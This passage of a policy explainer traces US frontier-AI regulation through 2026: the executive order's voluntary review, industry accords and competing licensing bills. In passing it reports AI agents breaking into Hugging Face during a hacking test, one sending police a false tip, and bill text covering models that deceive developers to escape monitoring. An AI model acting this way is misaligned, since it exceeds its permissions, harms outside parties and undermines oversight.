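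David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime. The Washington Post also credited calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk and Meta dispute the timing. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026) quotes Musk as writing that Trump spoke to him only "after declining to sign," and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. The evidence for Sacks's role is therefore stronger than for theirs.

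Not all of the industry opposed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump may also have needed little persuading to delay it. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation."

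The draft soon leaked. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported that companies could have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. The draft already contained the sentence disclaiming any mandatory licensing requirement. Trump had called the order a "blocker," but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* found that the text did not fully support this description, because no company would have had to submit anything. The opponents therefore stopped a voluntary scheme on May 21, rather than a licensing proposal, because they feared what it might become.

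Trump also faced pressure to go further. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from his political movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly in a White House faction that wanted the order signed.

Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war," because Trump signed practically the same document.

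Shortening the review period from 90 days to 30 makes some difference. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models under review at any time if it kept each for 90 days, and about two if it kept each for 30. The shorter period would also give its testers a third as much time to find a problem in each model.

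### What section 3 sets up

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the government's own defenses against hacking. The rules on frontier models are in Section 3, which gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to do two things.

They had to create classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

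They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building met the definition and then give the government access to it. The developer could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order allows a review of up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners. Press accounts often described the 30 days as ending at public release, which may be much later. Suppose a developer gives a model to its trusted partners on May 2 and puts it on sale on June 1. The government could have had it since April 2, two months before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does, so a developer that agreed to a 30-day review might still have to wait longer than that to release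 its model.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. If Heron could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking, it would not qualify as a covered frontier model. Romney's 2024 bill would have let officials review it for biological risks. The classified threshold makes planning harder for developers than a compute threshold would, because they cannot run a secret test on their own models, and the order lets the government share the assessments only "as appropriate."

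Section 3 does not specify what officials should do if they find a model too dangerous to release. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, had reported on May 20 that the draft would postpone this question, and the signed order did not answer it.

### What the no-licensing clause binds

Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a rule that makes developers get a license, a permit or other advance approval before they build a new AI model or make it available to others. The clause governs how section 3 is read, so an NSA official could not cite that section as authority to make Heron's developer wait for approval.

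Section 3(c) does not forbid licenses that rest on another law. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing statutory powers and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick therefore did not violate the order when he used export law ten days later to force Anthropic's new models offline. If Heron's developer received such a letter, it could challenge Lutnick's reading of the export statute, but it could not rely on section 3(c).

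Trump or a later president could delete the clause ruling out licensing with another order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, though the clause is a sign that Trump might veto it. The accounting firm EY observed that mandatory preclearance would probably need legislation, except where the government sets conditions for what it buys. Trump had therefore disclaimed a power he probably did not have. The clause mattered more as a political promise, meant to reassure companies and advisers who shared Sacks's fear.

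### The unpublished framework

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the administration spent July negotiating with companies over voluntary standards for releasing models. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the order does not classify the framework. The official replied that officials were not "going to broadcast" everything that was unclassified.

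The next day, the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But the government could publish its procedures, such as how it chooses trusted partners or how a developer can contest a decision, without revealing any test questions.

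The known details of the framework come from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but not open-weight models. It apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." In September, one source summarized the definition to Axios as the government telling developers, "you know what I mean."

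According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials asked developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers learn more from a finished model because its safeguards are in place, but by then the developer has usually planned the launch and has more to lose from a delay. Smaller laboratories worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. Critics have long said that licensing favors incumbents, and a voluntary review may do the same if buyers treat participation as a seal of quality.

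CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the framework.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. The same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have let the government stop a model. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Microsoft, which had proposed licensing in 2023, did not sign. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but no court can enforce them.

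Press reports in July suggested that the administration might create a regulator for AI. On October 4, Trump instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force," a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The name follows a September 29 order requiring agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

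The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to review AI's risks and existing laws and recommend what the government should do. Under its charter, it must address threats without overregulating, and Clayton had already rejected a pause in development. In an interview quoted by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared AI with aviation, where he said the government had promoted both the industry and safety. Aviation is an awkward precedent for an administration that has disclaimed licensing, because federal officials must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it with passengers. Clayton did not propose similar certification for AI.

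On October 17, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat," as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported. He mentioned an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, and said his group was considering mandatory incident reports. Mandatory reporting would go beyond the accord and would resemble the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it would not require companies to get approval before release.

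The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The task force's duties include advising on legislation that promotes the technology "without burdensome regulation," according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Clayton's group met the accord's signatories on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for preventing its models from unexpectedly entering other computer systems. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

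If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires annual audits. However, the auditors would start before the standards were due, and each company would apparently write its own standards. An auditor who thought Heron was unsafe could tell the company's board, but the published commitments do not let the auditor or the government delay Heron's release.

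### Whether voluntary review works as a license

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only." The think tank, which usually supports Democrats, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but considers the steps together equivalent to one. Its best evidence is OpenAI's experience.

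OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic. It limited the first release to selected partners at the government's request, which Altman announced as "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light." OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day, after 13 days in which it had behaved much like a company waiting for a license.

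The government can also apply pressure as a customer. OpenAI, which has a contract to provide AI services on the Pentagon's classified systems, had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. Section 2 of the June order directs officials to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models, so the officials who review a model may also influence how many customers it gets. TechTarget warned that businesses with federal contracts might find participation an "unofficial requirement." In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

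The suspension of Anthropic's models added to this pressure. A White House request therefore probably has much of the force of an order for the few American companies that build the best closed models.

But the government has less power under this arrangement than it would under a license. Heron's developer could decline the review and release Heron without breaking any law, and the government would then have to find a reason and a legal power to act against it. The export power that Commerce used in June is disputed, and the threat of losing federal contracts works only on companies that need them.

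There is also little evidence from the months since June. Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, and Forlini mentions no restriction on the launch. OpenAI agreed to its delay, but it may have had its own reasons for caution because its model had advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had already shown such caution by limiting Mythos on its own initiative. No major developer appears to have openly refused a review, so nobody knows whether the government would punish a refusal.

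The June suspension is weaker evidence of de facto licensing than it first appears. Officials had examined Fable 5 before its release, but that did not protect Anthropic when Commerce later objected. A license that worked like a drug approval would have protected the company unless the government had legal grounds to revoke it.

Before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein defended it partly by arguing that without a settled process, the government would deal with developers through back channels and might overreach in a crisis. The order did not prevent either problem. Commerce acted before the framework was ready, and the finished framework remained secret. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, this secrecy would let officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election while refusing the Democratic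 National Committee, and the public might never find out.

Sacks had warned that voluntary review might turn into licensing, and he was partly right about the pressure on companies. But his remedy would not have removed that pressure, because Commerce's export powers and the Pentagon's contracts did not depend on the order. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic the same letter even if Trump had never signed the order.

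## Bills since 2025 that would let the government stop a model

Congress had passed no law on when the government may stop an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a disputed reading of export law to take Anthropic's models offline. LawAI, a research organization, described the order as a "de facto licensing regime" and called for federal legislation. Members of both parties had already begun drafting bills. These differ most in whether a developer can sell a model like Heron if officials do nothing. The strictest bill would keep Heron off the market, while most of the others would allow the sale.

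### A ban and a licensing department

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. It is the only one of these proposals that would clearly require a license. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models that meet certain technical requirements. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect the models, which would also need approval before deployment.

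Heron's developer would need the department's approval before training the model and again before selling it on June 1. The project could not pass either stage without a response from the department. Traditional nuclear licensing has the same two-stage structure.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the department was running and had written its rules, so a shortage of experts or a delay in funding would make the pause longer. The 2023 proposals did not settle what developers should do while a new agency hired its staff.

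Sanders and Casar's bill would make superintelligence illegal. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," which is close to what most people mean by AGI. In 2023 Altman wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban AGI and license weaker models.

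The ban might cover some current models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill's definition, including the ability to speed up AI research and to access secured systems without authorization. Anthropic's Mythos arguably meets the unauthorized access criterion already, so it would fall under the ban if meeting one criterion were enough.

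Penalties could include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk describes the latter as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

Sanders argued for the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems broke into outside computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would attract. One cosponsor, California Democrat Ro Khanna, asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, so at least one opponent of a much milder bill has changed his position. The bill was still in committee in early November. Trump, who disclaimed licensing in June, would very probably veto it.

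### A testing program without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, two years after they published their framework. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy the materials needed, which could include a model's weights, code and training data. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

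The bill's ban on deployment depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test results, so the bill is less like a licensing law than it looks. If the department found that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, it would send the developer a formal report on the risk and recommend ways to contain it. The developer could still sell the model, provided it had taken part in the testing and supplied everything requested. A developer that refused to hand over the weights of a harmless model could not sell it.

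In practice the Secretary might have more power than this suggests. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and few limits on what the Secretary may request. An official worried about Heron could keep asking for more material, and the developer would be breaking the law until it complied. A court might eventually reject requests that were only a pretext for delay.

The bill's definitions are too broad to serve as a licensing standard. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software errors. The department would also collect data on the chance that a system would significantly erode "healthy labor markets." Such broad categories do little harm in a research program, but they would let a licensing agency refuse almost any applicant.

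Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the program as preparation for a licensing law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the tests. The program would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

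In 2023 the two senators asked for a license without specifying what an applicant must prove. Their 2025 bill would have the Energy Department study that question first. This order is sensible, though it postpones the license. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action.

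### Mandatory access before release

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote a bill in July 2026 that would make something like Trump's voluntary review compulsory. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a developer would have to register a frontier model with NIST and, at least 21 days before release, give the NSA access to it, including its weights. The bill covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities qualify.

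If Heron's developer gave the NSA access by May 11 and registered the model, the developer could sell it on June 1 regardless of what the testers found. The NSA would offer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary.

A developer that missed the deadline would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The guidance would then work somewhat like a permit, because the fine would keep growing until the NSA issued the guidance. But the minimum fine is small for a large company. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years averages about $4.6 million a day.

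A separate bill in September would have created an AI Safety Board and given the government access to models for 45 days before release, more than twice the period in Warner's July bill. Cruz stopped it on September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan's support. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as the legislative text for one part of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the draft, the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Commerce had taken Anthropic's models offline between the two versions, and the sponsors probably had this in mind, because the new section both grants the government power and limits it.

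Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

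The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the disaster would be years away, so the Secretary could argue that any model with a dangerous enough capability poses an imminent risk. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

Suppose the Secretary learns on June 1 that Heron, already on sale, can help someone make a dangerous virus. He could issue a provisional order that day, before completing a full finding. Normally he would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he could skip this step if he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait.

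The developer would have until June 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of receiving the request. He would have to show the developer the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would expire by July 16. To keep Heron off the market after that, he would have to issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional order expired. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new finding.

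The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but suing would not automatically put Heron back on sale. The government would bear the burden of proof at the hearing. Heron would be unavailable while the Secretary, or an official he chose, decided whether the government had met that burden.

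A suspension as short as Anthropic's 18 days could therefore end before a judge could review the evidence. It would still be better documented than Commerce's letter was, because the Secretary would have to state the preliminary basis for the order, explain what would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. He would not have to publish a provisional order, but he would have to publish his reasons if he rescinded it.

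The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out using another export letter for that purpose, but the limit depends on the government's reasons, so a future secretary could cite exports for military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that it does not apply. The bill partly addresses this by covering actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but the developer would have to prove the official's actual reasons.

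### How Commerce would learn of a danger

Officials can block a dangerous model only if they learn about it in time. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each "very large" developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

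The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a test similar to the safety case that Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023. Emergency orders would not depend on that test. If Heron were extremely useful to medical researchers, a verifier could reasonably accept some risk from it, but the Secretary could still suspend it without weighing the benefits.

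Smaller frontier developers would not need a verifier, but the Secretary could still suspend their models. The June draft exempted well-funded laboratories with little revenue, but the July bill would require them to publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents. The sponsors also expanded the list of incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

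*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the government would learn about far more incidents than it could act on. A stolen model or a loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt, but an emergency order requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If Heron broke into a few companies' computers during a test, Commerce would receive a report but might have no power to suspend the model.

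The compute threshold creates another gap. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with as little computation as DeepSeek used for R1, the Secretary could not suspend those models under this section.

An emergency order also would not solve the problem of open-weight models. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. Commerce could stop Heron's developer from publishing the weights, but again only if it learned of the danger and acted before release.

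The Under Secretary's office would have to license verifiers, process incident reports, set minimum standards for safety frameworks and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many of these duties and argues that the bill does little to establish the office. A short-staffed office would be a worse problem under a licensing law, because applicants would have to wait for it, while under this bill models would stay on the market.

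The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, when Crowell & Moring reviewed it. It would override state rules on frontier developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports, though Trahan's proposed rewrite would keep the stricter ones.

Other House members would let the government intervene only after harm has occurred. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who compared such controls to a car's brakes. The comparison overstates what the bill would let the government do, since a driver can brake before a crash.

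### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for now

On June 10, 2026, two days before Commerce's letter, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, writing that "it is time to go beyond transparency" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). It also opposed blocking state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

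Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the terms. Developers would have to test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators would regularly review the companies and their models. As in the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk.

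The government's power to stop a model would be much narrower. The government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the same thresholds from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

Only Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. If an evaluator reported that Heron could help someone make a dangerous virus, Heron would stay on sale until Commerce persuaded the judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron would come off the market before the developer argued its case.

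This difference would matter most when the evidence was disputed. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in a clear emergency, but a judge who heard conflicting experts might take weeks, and in that time a user could do serious harm with Heron. But a judge has less reason than a cabinet secretary to punish a company for criticizing the president or refusing a military contract. Anthropic has good reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon. It also has a commercial reason, because the draft would have prevented Commerce from taking Fable 5 offline by letter.

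OpenAI returned to supporting mandatory federal rules in stages. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would build on frameworks that states had already tried. According to a summary quoted in Zvi's commentary *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models. But Tech Jack Solutions reported that CAISI could not approve or block a release. Compulsory testing would therefore have given officials information about Heron but no way to stop it.

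On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He said that OpenAI would support state laws in the meantime. His proposals included mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These gates would check before release whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

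Such a gate is a license if an agency has to agree that Heron has passed, and a testing requirement if the developer runs the evaluation and decides for itself. If OpenAI meant a license, it had moved most of the way back to its 2023 position. The phrase alone does not show which it meant, and OpenAI had rejected a power to block releases only three months earlier.

The Next Web was skeptical, noting that a well-resourced laboratory already did everything on OpenAI's list. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may prefer predictable federal rules to differing state laws. But the company had a more direct reason to doubt voluntary commitments, because it had recently learned that its own agents had broken into another company's systems.

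In 2023, Altman and Microsoft asked for an agency that a developer would have to satisfy before it could proceed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is clearly asking for that now. Anthropic would now make the government prove its case to a judge. OpenAI would accept more mandatory testing than it did in 2025, but it has not clearly accepted that officials could refuse permission.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

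Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill relied on companies to certify themselves. By September 2026, the two senators were negotiating with Cruz over a bill that would let the government block a model.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms of the bill that Senate aides and others described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text.

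On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He said the committee would not act before the election, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Private testers would save the government from hiring a large technical staff, but they would depend on the industry for income unless the law changed how they were paid. Government testers would be more independent of the companies, but they would answer to political appointees and need skills that are scarce in the civil service. The power to block a model would also be less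 useful if officials relied entirely on a tester chosen by the developer, because they would have little basis for overruling that tester.

The senators had also not settled how much power the government would have. A bill could require proof of an immediate danger before officials block a release, as Anthropic's draft does, or let them act on a broader judgment that a model is unsafe. The block could take effect at once or only after a judge agreed. Each version would satisfy some senators and alarm others.

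Preemption made these disagreements harder to resolve, because a concession on one point could lose votes on another. A senator who wants strong safety rules might give up state laws in return for government tests and a real power to block models, but would have less reason to do so if negotiators weakened either one. Companies and their allies would tolerate a blocking power mainly to escape state laws, so weakening preemption could lose their support.

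The public accounts do not show which disagreement mattered most. Cruz may also have had other priorities. He canceled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. He may have stopped the AI Safety Board bill because he seriously objected to its terms or because he wanted to keep control of the subject in his own committee.

The table compares the proposals by the evidence or event that triggers them and by what happens if officials take no action.

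| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Default if officials do not act | Court review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Developing or releasing a covered advanced model | New AI department | Model stays off the market | None described in the sponsors' summary | In committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Releasing a model above 10^26 operations | Secretary of Energy runs the tests | Release allowed if the developer has met its duties | No special procedure | In committee |
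| Warner's July bill | Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | NSA tests; attorney general enforces | Release allowed 21 days after access, once registered | No special procedure | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Model stays available | After a final order | In committee |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Not settled | Company could challenge a block | No agreed bill |
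| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Model stays available | Before any halt | Private draft |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

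## What it would take for a license to become law

Democrats will control both chambers when the 120th Congress opens in January 2027, and any member can introduce a licensing bill on the first day. The history of drug law suggests what else the bill would need. Congress began to require permission for new drugs only after a disaster. By then it had the votes, an agency with some knowledge of drugs, and a rough idea of what an applicant should prove.

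### What a disaster did for drug law

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906. Congress failed to enact it for five years, even though President Franklin Roosevelt's party held more than two-thirds of both chambers from 1935.

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied they contained alcohol. That November, the agriculture secretary, whose department then included the FDA, recommended licensing new drugs. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the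 deaths.

The second disaster led to legislation faster. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 a committee had weakened his bill. In July the public learned that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up the application for thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed a stronger bill, and President John F. Kennedy signed it in October. Because legislators used a bill they already had, the law made companies prove that a drug was effective, a requirement that would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

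In both cases the disaster saved a bill that was already before Congress. The requirement to submit new drugs to the FDA was added late to the 1938 bill.

### Why the 2026 incidents had not done the same

The closest thing to such a shock in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Smaller incidents followed. In one, an agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

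Nobody appears to have died in any of these incidents. The victim in July was a technology company, whose losses were much harder to picture than a poisoned child.

A license to release a model would not have prevented the July breach either, because the agents were still being tested inside OpenAI. Only a license that covered development and internal use could have applied. The Elixir deaths pointed directly to a missing rule about sales, but the breach pointed to problems of computer security and liability at least as much as to the lack of a license. Several members of Congress responded along those lines. Crowell & Moring list a bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Another, by the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have NIST write security standards for organizations that use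 agents.

Trump responded with the voluntary accord of September 29. Roosevelt and Kennedy already wanted stronger drug laws before the disasters of their presidencies, so those disasters did not also have to change the president's mind.

Still, the lack of a license by December is fairly weak evidence that the breach will never lead to one. Less than five months had passed, including the August recess and an election campaign. Congress took longer than that to pass the 1938 act after the deaths, even though it had already been discussing the bill for years. In July 2026 Congress had no active bill that clearly required a license for frontier models. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in September.

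### Counting votes

Democrats won at least 259 House seats in November, with three races undecided, and Republicans won at least 173, as ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported. The Senate will divide 56 to 44, counting the independents who sit with the Democrats. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a licensing bill, it needs this many Republicans:

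| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

If Democrats won all three undecided races, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Each Democrat who voted no would add one to the number of Republicans needed for the last three steps.

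Getting four Republican senators to support a license is possible. Hawley and Jerry Moran, who backed licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024, hold seats that were not up for election in 2026. But Hawley's more recent bill postpones the license, and there is no sign that two more Republicans would support one. Some Democrats might also object, as several did to California's SB 1047.

Overriding a veto would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and roughly a sixth of House Republicans. Trump told The New York Times after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He added that he was open to working with Democrats on good ideas.

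Some AI legislation does attract large bipartisan majorities. On November 9 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and who pays for data centers' electricity, six votes more than a veto override requires. But the bill does not address whether a developer may release a model.

### What voters said they wanted

The same distinction applies to the polling. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe what looks like the same 56 percent as voters moved by "AI and data centers." The difference matters because a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on AI safety. In the NBC poll, 76 percent would oppose a new data center in their own community.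 CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports majorities against local data centers, including people who expected AI to do more harm than good. The two concerns overlap, but neither network's reported figures measure support for a license.

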